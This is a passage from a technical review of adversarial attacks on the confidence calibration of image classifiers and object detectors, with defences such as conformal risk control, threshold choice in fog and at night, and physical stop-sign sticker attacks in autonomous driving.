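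*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a second way to cause denial of service. Operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration as well as accuracy, and may withdraw a model for investigation when either looks abnormal. An attacker who spoils the calibration can therefore take the system out of use, even if the labels are still right.

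Raising confidence lets the classifier's existing errors pass the threshold meant to catch them, so the attacker doesn't have to cause any new ones. At a mean confidence of 0.998, at most 2% of the ResNet-50's answers can score below 0.9, but 2.8% are wrong, so some errors must pass a threshold of 0.9. Obadinma and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to brake before a stop sign because later stages relied on a misreading.

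The attack that lowers confidence is also easier to notice than the one that raises it. A fall in mean confidence from 0.98 to 0.59 is visible without any labelled data, although fog could have a similar effect. A rise from 0.980 to 0.998 would be easy to miss.

### Effect on selective classification

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, had already shown what such attacks do to a classifier that withholds its least confident answers. Their attack calculates how the confidence in the predicted label depends on each pixel, then changes the image by one step of fixed size to lower the confidence if the label is right and raise it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, the attack leaves the original image as it was.

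The table gives the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible coverage, for EfficientNet-B0, a compact network that labels 77.7% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. In the black-box tests, the attacker saw only the network's labels and calculated the steps on ten other networks.

| Attack | Mean size of step, in brightness levels | Average error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
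| None | 0 | 6.9% |
| Black-box | 1.1 | 18.5% |
| Black-box | 7.4 | 30.1% |
| White-box | 0.1 | 29.2% |
| White-box | 0.7 | 55.3% |

Under the strongest of these attacks, almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong, although overall accuracy was still 77.7%. The smallest white-box steps, about a tenth of a brightness level, would mostly be lost when the image was saved as an 8-bit file, so an attacker who relies on them needs access to the values fed into the network. Many of the larger white-box steps would survive because they exceed half a level and round up to a full one. Most of the black-box steps would also survive.

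Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which images to decline. On CIFAR-10, a version that accepted 77.8% of the images had an error rate of 0.67% among them. An attack with steps of at most 0.005, about one brightness level, raised that rate to 8.29% at the same coverage. Out of 10,000 images, the number of accepted errors rose from about 52 to about 645. The network made only 646 errors in total, so the selection output filtered out almost none of them. The attack did slightly more damage when it targeted the ordinary softmax score than when it targeted the selection output.

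Ensembles helped most against the smallest changes. With white-box steps of at most 0.0005, the average error among accepted answers was 26.9% for a single ResNet-50 and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. With steps of at most 0.005, the average errors were 55.5% and 51.1%.

Like the maximum miscalibration attack, this one requires the true labels, which an attacker can approximate with another accurate classifier. Galil and El-Yaniv add that some attackers won't care whether the labels are correct and will raise the confidence of the ones they want accepted.

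### Detecting the altered images

A calibration attack doesn't have to push the image across a decision boundary, so it can be harder to detect than an ordinary attack. Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors. One estimates how an image's neighbours are spread out in the network's internal signals, one measures how far those signals lie from the average for the nearest class, and one analyses the image's Fourier frequencies. The table gives the share of traffic-sign images that each detector correctly classified as attacked or unattacked.

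| Detector | Ordinary Squares attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of neighbours | 77.1% | 68.1% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Distance from class average | 89.6% | 77.8% | 74.9% | 79.0% |
| Fourier frequencies | 98.0% | 79.0% | 50.5% | 79.0% |

The detector that was most accurate on ordinary attacks did no better than chance against the overconfidence attack. But that attack stops as soon as the confidence exceeds 0.99, and the median search ended after one query, so many of the attacked signs may have been almost unchanged, leaving little to detect.

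The detectors did much better against the white-box versions. On traffic signs, they sorted 86 to 94% of images correctly under the white-box underconfidence attack, compared with 89 to nearly 100% under an ordinary gradient attack. The losses were larger on CIFAR-100, where the Fourier detector's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 65.5% with the black-box search and from 100% to 67.0% with the gradient attack.

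### Recalibration and altered scores

Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. These are the traffic-sign results for the ResNet-50.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 |
| Spline recalibration | 0.972 | 0.018 | 0.129 |
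| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.972 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.097 |
| Adversarial training | 0.962 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.968 | 0.020 | 0.324 |

Temperature scaling hardly helped. Spline recalibration, which fits a flexible curve from reported to corrected confidence, worked well on the signs but left the ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.681 on CIFAR-100, worse than the 0.606 it had with no defence.

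Adversarial Attack on Attackers, the defence with the lowest ECE on the signs, slightly alters the scores that the classifier returns to misdirect a search that relies on them. This protects against an attacker who learns only from those scores, but someone who has the network can compute the original logits and search on those instead. The result therefore resembles the false robustness that Raina and colleagues found in text classifiers.

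Compression scaling, a defense designed by Obadinma and colleagues, moves all scores into the top of the range, typically the top three or four of 15 equal bins. In a simplified version that maps the whole scale evenly onto 0.8 to 1, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.99. Since the classifier is right on 97% of the signs, the average score can't be far from its accuracy, even under attack. But the scaling keeps the scores in order, so a wrong answer that the attack has raised above a right one stays above it. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that users could still filter out the lowest-scoring images, because raising confidence is slow and many errors will remain near the bottom. They didn't measure how well this works, and Galil and El-Yaniv's results give reason to doubt that it would work well.

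### Adversarial training

Adversarial training helps protect the label, but whether it also protects the confidence depends on the test. The table gives the ECE before and after the most harmful attack tried in each case. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rows come from Emde and colleagues, and the other two come from Obadinma and colleagues. Emde and colleagues grouped answers slightly differently.

| Images and largest pixel change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
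|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2 levels | 3.7% → 47.2% | 9.0% → 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 3.1% → 18.8% | 20.7% → 25.6% |
| Traffic signs, 13 levels | 1.9% → 41.9% | 1.7% → 16.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 levels | 5.2% → 60.6% | 3.5% → 43.1% |

In every row, the attack increased the calibration error of the adversarially trained network less than that of the ordinary one. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary one was under attack. Obadinma and colleagues found the same trade-off in three of the strongest defences on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, these defences had an ECE of 14 to 19% before the attack and 21 to 25% after, and classified only 62 to 69% of images correctly, compared with 88% for the undefended ResNet-50. The researchers consider these defences unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration.

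Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that adversarial training gives no significant protection against their attack, although in their results it helped somewhat when the steps were small. With white-box steps of at most 0.0005, the average error among accepted answers was 14.5% for an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 and 29.2% for the ordinary one. At 0.005, the adversarially trained model no longer did better, with an error of 57.0% against 55.3% for the ordinary one. They suspect that standard adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to cross the decision boundary and neglects smaller ones.

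### Training on underconfident examples

Cheng and colleagues proposed training on images that an attack has made the network doubt. Their inverse adversarial attack minimises the usual training penalty for the correct label plus λ times the penalty for departing from equal probabilities. The total is lowest when the correct label has a probability of

(1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

and every other label has (λ/K) / (1 + λ). With ten labels and λ = 5, these are 0.25 and 0.083. The correct label always leads by 1/(1 + λ), so in theory it always wins. A larger λ lowers the confidence further but leaves a smaller lead, and an imperfect search is then more likely to end on a wrong label. The attack reduced the ResNet-50's confidence in the photograph of the Samoyed from 0.401 to 0.023, with the label still correct.

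Inverse adversarial training adds such images to the training data with their correct labels, so the network learns to be confident about them. In tests on CIFAR-10, it gave the best resistance to the inverse attack, and combining it with ordinary adversarial training also preserved resistance to attacks on the label. Confidence-calibrated training did poorly here because it makes the network unsure of altered images, which is what an attacker seeking refusals wants. A developer who adopts it to stop confident misclassifications therefore makes denial of service easier.

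The evidence for inverse training is limited, because Cheng and colleagues tested it against the kind of attack they had trained on and reported no results for their planned comparison with the underconfidence attack. Obadinma and colleagues similarly trained on both underconfident and overconfident images. On traffic signs, the ECE after the attack was 0.324, twice the figure for ordinary adversarial training. They had generated the training images with a gradient attack but tested with the random search, so the protection may not carry over from one attack to another.

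### Certified bounds on calibration

Emde and colleagues look for a limit on the damage to calibration that holds for every attack up to a given size. They start from Gaussian smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. For changes up to a certain length, the method guarantees that the label stays the same and that the confidence stays between lower bound l and upper bound u. These guarantees apply to single images, but calibration is a property of the whole set of images.

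The Brier score, another measure of how well confidence matches results, is the easier one to bound. In the version used here, it is the average squared gap between the confidence and 1 for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one. Because no permitted attack can change a certified label, the worst case has every right answer at its lower bound and every wrong one at its upper bound:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × [ sum over right answers of (1 − l)² + sum over wrong answers of u² ]

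Suppose a classifier gives ten answers. Nine are right, each with a confidence of 0.9, which an attack could reduce to as low as 0.7. The tenth is wrong with a confidence of 0.6, which an attack could raise to as high as 0.8. The Brier score, computed here as the mean squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, is 0.045 without an attack and at most 0.145 with one.

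The same confidences don't always give the worst ECE, because gaps can cancel within a group. Suppose there are only two answers, a right one at its lower bound of 0.6 and a wrong one at its upper bound, also 0.6. They fall into the same group, which has an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is only 0.1. If the attacker lowers the wrong answer's confidence to 0.5, the answers fall into different groups with gaps of 0.4 and 0.5, and the ECE rises to 0.45.

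Finding the worst case therefore means choosing each answer's group as well as its exact confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it approximately. The Brier bound is a proven limit, but the ECE bound is an estimate that will be too low if the search misses the true worst case. Emde and colleagues also train networks on attacks that maximise these two measures, and report that this can improve the certified calibration.

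Smoothing reduces accuracy. When Obadinma and colleagues applied it to 100 CIFAR-100 images, the guaranteed lower bounds on confidence did not differ significantly between attacked and unattacked images. But the smoothed network's certified accuracy was only 74% on the unattacked images and 59% on those altered by the underconfidence attack.

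## Object detector thresholds in fog and at night

Fog and darkness can lower the confidence scores of correct detections even without an attacker. An object detector discards every box below its operating threshold, so when the scores of real vehicles and pedestrians fall, it reports fewer of them. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect and proposed a rule for choosing the threshold. When they wrote the preprint, which describes work in progress, they had tested separate thresholds for each kind of weather but had not yet run the planned main evaluation of the rule.

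### One threshold in several kinds of weather

Taylor and colleagues kept the weights of a standard detector, YOLOv8x, fixed and varied only the threshold. They tested it on two sets of road images: DAWN, which contains real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K, which contains frames from car cameras by day and night. An object counts as missed if no box left after thresholding has the right class and matches it. Two boxes usually match if their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5.

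The researchers set a miss budget of 20%, meaning the detector may miss a fifth of the objects in an image on average. They chose each threshold on one set of images and measured the misses on others.

| Test images | Threshold chosen on | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All DAWN weather types together | 25.1% | not reported |
| DAWN, each weather type | The same weather type | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
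| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | not reported |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | within budget | 43–117 |

The single DAWN threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data, so the result is not due to an unlucky split. The pooled average hides this because only 256 of the 889 DAWN images with clean labels show fog. A pooled miss rate of exactly 20%, for example, could combine 25.1% in fog with about 18% in the other images.

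Meeting the budget at night produces 117 false alarms per image, or about 3,500 per second at 30 frames per second. A tracker can filter out many of them, because false boxes often don't persist from frame to frame, but a planner could not brake for each one. Taylor and colleagues found only one earlier study that reported how many false alarms came with a guaranteed miss rate, and it dealt with lung nodules in CT scans.

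Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather. The researchers tried to estimate it from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not detect fog.

Lowering the threshold can recover an object only if the detector has drawn a box for it. Depending on the conditions, 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest the researchers kept, so this detector cannot meet a 10% miss budget at any threshold. Where 18% of objects have no matching box, a 20% budget leaves room to miss only another 2% of objects, which helps explain why the threshold has to be low enough to let through so many weak boxes.

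### Conformal risk control

Taylor and colleagues chose these thresholds by conformal risk control. This method uses calibration images, in which the objects are known, to keep the expected share of missed objects within a budget α.

1. Run the detector on n calibration images and keep even the weakest boxes.
2. For each candidate threshold τ, calculate the miss fraction Lᵢ(τ) of every image. Lowering the threshold adds boxes, so this fraction can fall or stay the same but never rise.
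3. Add one imaginary image in which the detector misses everything, with a miss fraction of 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the average over all n + 1 images is at most α:

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose there are nine calibration images, three candidate thresholds and a budget of 0.2.

| Threshold | Sum of the nine miss fractions | Ordinary average | Average with the imaginary image |
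|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The ordinary average would allow a threshold of 0.3, but conformal risk control chooses 0.1.

The imaginary image stands in for the next image the detector will process. Suppose we knew that image's miss fractions and chose the highest threshold at which the average over all n + 1 real images was at most α. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss fraction is that average. We do not know its actual miss fraction, but it cannot exceed 1. Using 1 instead can only lower the chosen threshold or leave it unchanged, and a lower threshold cannot increase the misses. The expected miss fraction is therefore at most α, whatever the detector's design and however poor its calibration.

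The allowance for the imaginary image is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks as n grows. With 128 calibration images, half of the DAWN fog set, and a budget of 20%, the calibration average can be as high as 19.4%. Small budgets need many more images because the allowance alone can use up the whole budget. A budget of 1% requires at least 99 images, even if the detector misses nothing in them, and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999.

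Andéol and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new images, not for each image separately. A detector could meet a 20% limit on missed objects by finding everything in four images and nothing in the fifth. If the fifth is the one with low sun, the misses will come in a long run of consecutive frames, which a tracker can't bridge. The miss fraction also treats all objects alike, so missing one distant parked car among ten objects counts the same as missing the pedestrian in front of the car.

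### SeqCRC

A detector can also find an object but draw its box in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. SeqCRC (sequential conformal risk control), Andéol and colleagues' method, covers these errors. It first sets the confidence threshold, then sets a margin for enlarging every remaining box and a rule for listing several possible labels per box.

The second step depends on the first, because the threshold determines which boxes need margins. Fitting the threshold and the margins on the same images would break the argument for the guarantee, so SeqCRC calculates two thresholds. One counts the imaginary image as a complete miss, as before, and the other counts it as having no misses. In the example, the first threshold is 0.1 and the second is 0.3, where the average is 1.3/10, or 0.13. SeqCRC fits the margins using only the boxes above 0.3, but keeps all boxes above 0.1 on new images.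 With fewer boxes to choose from, the nearest box to each object tends to be further away, so the fitted margins are wide enough for the longer list.

Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They set error limits of 2% for the threshold and 5% each for position and label. With the detector DETR, the most economical settings kept 18.9 boxes per image and enlarged them by an average factor of 1.06. Measured errors were close to the limits, at 1.8% for the threshold and 5.1% for position. With YOLOv8x, SeqCRC kept 11.7 boxes per image.

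SeqCRC's threshold step should be used carefully in safety work, because the two loss functions in the main experiments compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects. If an image shows two pedestrians and the detector boxes two shadows instead, the loss is zero. The problem appears only in the second step, where SeqCRC needs a very large margin to stretch a shadow's box over a pedestrian. Taylor and colleagues used a loss that requires each object to have its own matching box.

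They also reproduced the COCO experiment and got similar numbers of boxes but much smaller margins. In one configuration, the boxes grew by a factor of 1.24, against 4.54 in the original. They traced the difference to code that probably misplaced the boxes when it processed several images at once. On a small test set, processing eight images at a time raised their own factor from 1.24 to 4.70. The original configuration had still met its overall error budget of 10%, with an error of 9.8%. Conformal risk control can therefore hide a serious fault in a detector, because it keeps the error within budget by making the boxes larger or more numerous. Checks on such a system should cover the size and number of the boxes as well as the error rate.

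### Pricing a missed object

A fixed miss budget does not limit the number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues propose instead that developers set λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. Let p be the probability that a box contains a real object.

Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − p and discarding it λp, so the earlier rule for discarding boxes becomes: keep the box when

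p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms (λ = 9), the threshold is 0.1. Keeping a box with a probability of 0.15 has an expected loss of 0.85 false alarms, and discarding it has an expected loss of 1.35, so the detector keeps it. For a box with a probability of 0.05, the losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so the detector discards it. At exactly 0.1, both losses are 0.9. Of 1,000 such boxes, 100 are real, so keeping them all causes 900 false alarms, and discarding them all causes 100 misses, which count as much as 900 false alarms.

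Developers who don't choose λ explicitly still set it implicitly through their choice of threshold. Many tune the threshold to maximise the F₁ score, which gives equal weight to the share of objects found and the share of predicted boxes that are correct. On the BDD100K training images, this corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, so a missed pedestrian is treated as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Even the F₂ score, which gives more weight to finding objects, corresponds to a λ of only 6.2.

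A miss budget can imply a very high λ. Suppose a night image contains ten objects, and lowering the threshold reduces misses from 36% to 20% but adds 100 false alarms. The detector finds 1.6 more objects, with about 63 extra false alarms for each. That ratio may be acceptable for a pedestrian at close range, but not for a parked car 200 metres away.

The two approaches also differ on whether thresholds should depend on the weather. Under the cost rule, separate thresholds for each weather type raised or lowered the total cost by at most 3%. If a given score corresponds to roughly the same probability in fog as in clear air, the same threshold minimizes total cost in both, and fewer objects score above it in fog. Under a fixed miss budget, the threshold still has to be lower in fog, even if most of the extra boxes are false.

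The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and raw detector scores often aren't calibrated. Taylor and colleagues estimate p with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs are the box's score, size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, and signals from inside the detector. They fitted it on 21,831 BDD100K frames with 3.34 million boxes. On new BDD100K frames, the expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.11 percentage points. But each frame has about 150 boxes, most of them presumably false and easy to recognise as such, and the small calibration errors on these boxes dominate the average, so the researchers also checked the boxes near each threshold.

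In fog, that check showed that 17% of the DAWN boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1%, the threshold for λ = 10, were real. Discarding such a box gives an average loss of 1.7 and keeping it gives 0.83, but the rule discards it if its estimated probability is just under the threshold. At that point, the detector behaves as if λ were about 5. The plan is to test recalibration for each kind of weather, and to apply conformal risk control to λ so that it never falls below the value a miss budget requires.

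### Detector calibration

Calibration compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) explains that detector calibration uses precision instead, which is the share of reported boxes that are correct. The paper measures calibration with detection ECE (D-ECE), which groups boxes by confidence and can also group them by position and size, since a detector may be well calibrated for large boxes in the middle of an image but overconfident about small ones at the edge.

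D-ECE counts a box as correct once it overlaps an object well enough, so a barely acceptable box earns as much as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, criticised measures that leave out the quality of the box. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), their alternative, localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU. For each class it is

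sum over groups of (share of boxes in the group) × | precision × mean IoU − mean confidence |

and the final figure is the average over classes. Suppose a group of boxes has a mean confidence of 0.8, a precision of 0.9 and a mean IoU of 0.8. D-ECE treats the detector as underconfident by 0.1. LaECE compares 0.8 with 0.72 and treats it as overconfident by 0.08. A planner that needs to know how much room a pedestrian takes up would care about the second figure.

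Measured calibration also depends on which boxes are included. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Five have a confidence of 0.9 and a precision of 0.7, which is badly overconfident. The other 95 have a confidence and precision of 0.02. The average gap between confidence and precision across all 100 boxes is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, which looks excellent. With an operating threshold of 0.5, only the five overconfident boxes remain, and the gap is 0.2. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024) that common tests measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of boxes. They measured both on the boxes that remain after thresholding, which are the ones a deployed system would use.

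On street scenes with artificial fog, recalibration with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from scores to observed results, reduced a variant of LaECE from 18.5 to 10.0. The boxes were still less accurate in fog, because recalibration adjusts only the scores and can't move a misplaced box or add a missing one.

Oksuz and colleagues argue that a detector should be judged at its operating threshold, because the usual benchmark score averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. They trained a version of the Faster R-CNN detector on one collection of road images, set a threshold for each class using similar images, and tested it on another collection. Even with an IoU of just 0.1 counted as a match, it missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of the boxes it kept were false. For 1,000 objects, that is 581 misses and about 64 false alarms. With λ = 9, the misses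 would make up nearly 99% of the weighted error. The test images covered all kinds of weather and came from a different source than the training images, so it isn't clear how much weather contributed to the errors.

Separate thresholds for each class can help. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) reports that rare classes tend to have lower scores, so a single threshold discards more of their boxes. Class-specific thresholds improved a standard accuracy score by up to about nine points in a system that linked boxes across video frames. The self-aware detector that Oksuz and colleagues propose can also reject a whole image. The car's other systems can respond to that rejection, whereas they receive no signal when a detector silently discards boxes.

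### Areas without boxes

None of these calibration measures counts objects without a box, and the rule of Taylor and colleagues has the same limit. Summing 1 − p over the remaining boxes gives the expected number of false alarms without any labels. For example, boxes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.15 imply 1.35 false alarms. Summing p over the discarded boxes would give the expected number of real objects discarded. Neither sum includes the 11 to 18% of objects that never had a matching box.

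The model of Riedlinger and colleagues estimates a density of objects at every pixel, so it can give a probability that an area without boxes is empty. They tested it by placing 50 random rectangles on each image of German street scenes, computing the probability that each rectangle contained no object centre, and checking these probabilities against the images. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, one version of the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.003. A network of the same design that labels every pixel as road or something else had an ECE of 0.22, because the calculation multiplies the pixel probabilities as if pixels were independent. If each of 1,000 pixels is road with a probability of 0.999, the product is only 0.37, although the patch is almost certainly clear.

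Applying the same multiplication to the internal scores of Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet, gave an ECE of 0.99. An error that large means the detectors gave almost no probability to patches being clear when nearly all of them were. Neither detector was designed for this use, so the figure shows that their scores can't be used to estimate whether a patch is clear, not that they detect objects badly.

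The new model's three versions scored 49 to 55% on the standard accuracy measure, below Faster R-CNN at 59% and CenterNet at 57%, and one of them ran at 16 frames per second instead of 29. The very low ECE applies only to object centres. A lorry's centre can lie outside a patch of road that the lorry partly covers, so a planner needs the probability that no part of an object is in the way. The ECE for that probability was 0.07 to 0.11 on rectangles of 1,000 pixels. The researchers trained and tested each model on images from the same collection, so the results don't show whether the probabilities would still be reliable in fog.

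### Thresholds for pedestrians within braking distance

Another way to choose a threshold is to start with the people a car must not miss. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) defines them by braking distance. The paper carries a 2022 copyright notice, so its detectors are older than its date suggests. A car travelling at 30 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs about 12 metres to stop and covers another 4 during 0.4 seconds of processing. Adding a 2-metre safety gap and the 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car gives 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in the images used. The paper counts clearly visible pedestrians of at least that pixel height as foreground.

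The researchers looked for the highest confidence threshold at which the detector misses as few foreground pedestrians as possible, ideally none. They trained 44 detectors, 11 of each of four designs, and tested them on images with 348 foreground pedestrians. The threshold varied widely even between detectors of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to choose its threshold again.

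Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. The other 37 missed none, but in doing so produced what the paper calls ghost detections, which are false boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. The detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image. Its design had the worst average score on the usual benchmark, which contains many small, distant pedestrians and averages over several thresholds.

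By the usual statistical rule, finding all 348 pedestrians is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, and the result is optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on those same pedestrians. The foreground also excludes partly hidden pedestrians, of whom there were 932 at all distances, so somebody stepping out from behind a parked van might not count. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, and the smallest pedestrians that matter are about 93 pixels high instead of 190. Fog would make them even harder to detect. Conformal risk control could use foreground misses as its loss, which would combine a guarantee with a more relevant definition of a miss, though a small budget would again need many calibration images.

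### Conformal guarantees under attack

All these guarantees require new images to resemble the calibration images. Weather breaks this condition, and an attacker can break it deliberately. If an attacker pushes a pedestrian's score below the threshold, the guarantee doesn't cover the missed detection, because the calibration images included no attacked images.

If an attacker can alter 5% of the images and hide every object in them, the expected miss fraction rises by at most five percentage points, from 20% to 25%. Even this small average increase can be dangerous if the attacked images are the ones taken just before a crossing. If every new image may be attacked, the only upper bound on the expected miss fraction is 100%.

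Lowering a detector's threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real object but easier to create a false one. Many detectors compute each score from a logit z as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). To hide a real box that scores 0.7, an attacker has to lower its logit by about 0.85 if the threshold is 0.5, and by about 3.0 if it is 0.1. To raise a false box from 0.01 to the threshold, the attacker has to increase its logit by about 4.6 if the threshold is 0.5, but only about 2.4 if it is 0.1. Lowering the threshold for bad weather therefore helps an attacker who wants the car to brake for an object that isn't there.

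Robust conformal methods restore the guarantee for attacks up to a stated size. The survey of earlier work in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the requirement for conformal risk control: the developer must know the worst miss fraction that any permitted attack could cause on every calibration image. The rule then becomes

(worst L₁(τ) + … + worst Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

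The earlier argument still holds because each worst case is a fixed property of its image, and the new image's worst case is as likely as any other to be the largest. If the original image comes from the same source as the calibration images and the attack stays within the permitted size, the expected miss fraction is at most α.

A threshold that is already low may leave too little room for this protection. Suppose permitted attacks cannot move a box and can lower its score by at most 0.15. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 then needs a threshold of 0.15 to keep its guarantee. If bad weather has already forced the threshold down to 0.1, the new threshold would be below zero, so no threshold can meet the budget.

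Finding the worst case is also difficult. The guarantee needs a proof that the miss fraction can't exceed some value, but an ordinary attack shows only that it can get at least as high as the attack made it. The methods in the survey obtain such proofs for classifiers by adding random noise and averaging the results, by using software that checks all permitted changes mathematically, or by using networks designed so that a small change in the input can only cause a small change in the output. One method also covers attackers who tamper with the calibration data. Most of this work guarantees that a set of possible labels includes the right one, which doesn't help if the detector never reports the object.

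*Detection as Regression* (2020) limits how far an attack can move a detector's box. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. If the attack's total length is no more than the standard deviation σ of the noise, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original coordinates. For example, if the left edge of a box has a median of 400 pixels and those percentiles are 392 and 409, the attack can move the median at most 8 pixels left or 9 pixels right. The method works with existing detectors but multiplies the computation. On the laptop that Taylor and colleagues used, YOLOv8x took at least 0.15 seconds per image, so 100 noisy copies would take at least 15 seconds.

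Guarantees against changes of limited total length suit small alterations spread over an image. Fog alters nearly every pixel by a large amount, so they wouldn't cover it, and a developer would still have to calibrate for each kind of weather. A printed patch or sticker, as in the experiments on stop signs, changes a few pixels drastically. To counter patches that hide objects, *ObjectSeeker* (2022) masks different parts of the image and runs the detector on each masked version. If a mask covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the object in what remains, the patch cannot hide it. To certify an object, ObjectSeeker checks every permitted position of the patch, but the result holds only for the patch sizes, shapes and positions that the developer has specified, and the check requires knowing where the object is. It can therefore measure how many labelled objects in a test set are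 protected, but it can't detect whether a patch is hiding somebody ahead of a moving car.

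## Altered and obscured stop signs

An attacker can make a stop sign hard to recognise by putting stickers on it, but fog, low sun, a tree or a parked ambulance can do the same. Researchers have studied both kinds of interference on stop signs, so their effects on confidence can be compared more directly than in most cases. A roadside attacker has less control over the image than the attackers in earlier sections, who changed pixel values directly. The alteration has to work after it is printed, and from distances and angles that change as the car approaches.

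### Stickers that change the label

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make classifiers mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. They attacked two classifiers they built themselves, so they knew all the weights. LISA-CNN sorts American signs into 17 classes with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German traffic-sign benchmark, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and is 95.7% accurate.

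Their software searched for a single pattern that would produce the chosen wrong label in many views of the sign. One result was a poster that covered the sign and looked like a faded stop sign. The others were stickers that resembled graffiti or black-and-white abstract art, which passers-by tend to ignore.

The researchers photographed each altered sign in the lab from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They published the confidence for every photograph, so readers can count how many wrong answers would pass a given threshold.

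| Alteration and classifier | Wrong labels, out of 15 | Confidence of wrong labels | Accepted at 0.75 | Accepted at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, LISA-CNN | 15 | 0.57–0.93 | 12 | 3 |
| Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 11 | 0.21–0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Art stickers, LISA-CNN | 15 | 0.37–0.79 | 4 | 0 |
| Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 13 | 0.55–0.99 | 12 | 8 |

The paper's headline figures count only photographs that received the attacker's intended label. By this measure, the art stickers succeeded in 100% of photographs on LISA-CNN and 80% on GTSRB-CNN. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the attack on GTSRB-CNN would have been more successful, because the threshold would have rejected LISA-CNN's labels for all 15 photographs but accepted eight wrong labels from GTSRB-CNN.

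The search rewarded higher confidence in the wrong label, even past the decision boundary. The low scores on LISA-CNN are therefore probably because some of the effect was lost between computing the alteration and photographing the real sign, or because a few stickers can have only a limited effect on that network. A fainter alteration, confined to the arrow of a right-turn sign, made LISA-CNN mislabel all 15 photographs, but never with a confidence above 0.52.

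The researchers also filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame. The poster produced the intended label in 100% of these frames on LISA-CNN. The art stickers did so in 84.8% of frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN. A majority vote over several frames, which Eykholt and colleagues expect a car to use, would not correct errors this frequent, because the same stickers are in every frame.

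In all these tests, a person cropped each image to the sign before the classifier received it. With rougher, partly random crops, LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the images of signs with art stickers, and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them, but they gave the attack's target label in only 70% and 60% of images, respectively.

### Wrong labels and missed signs

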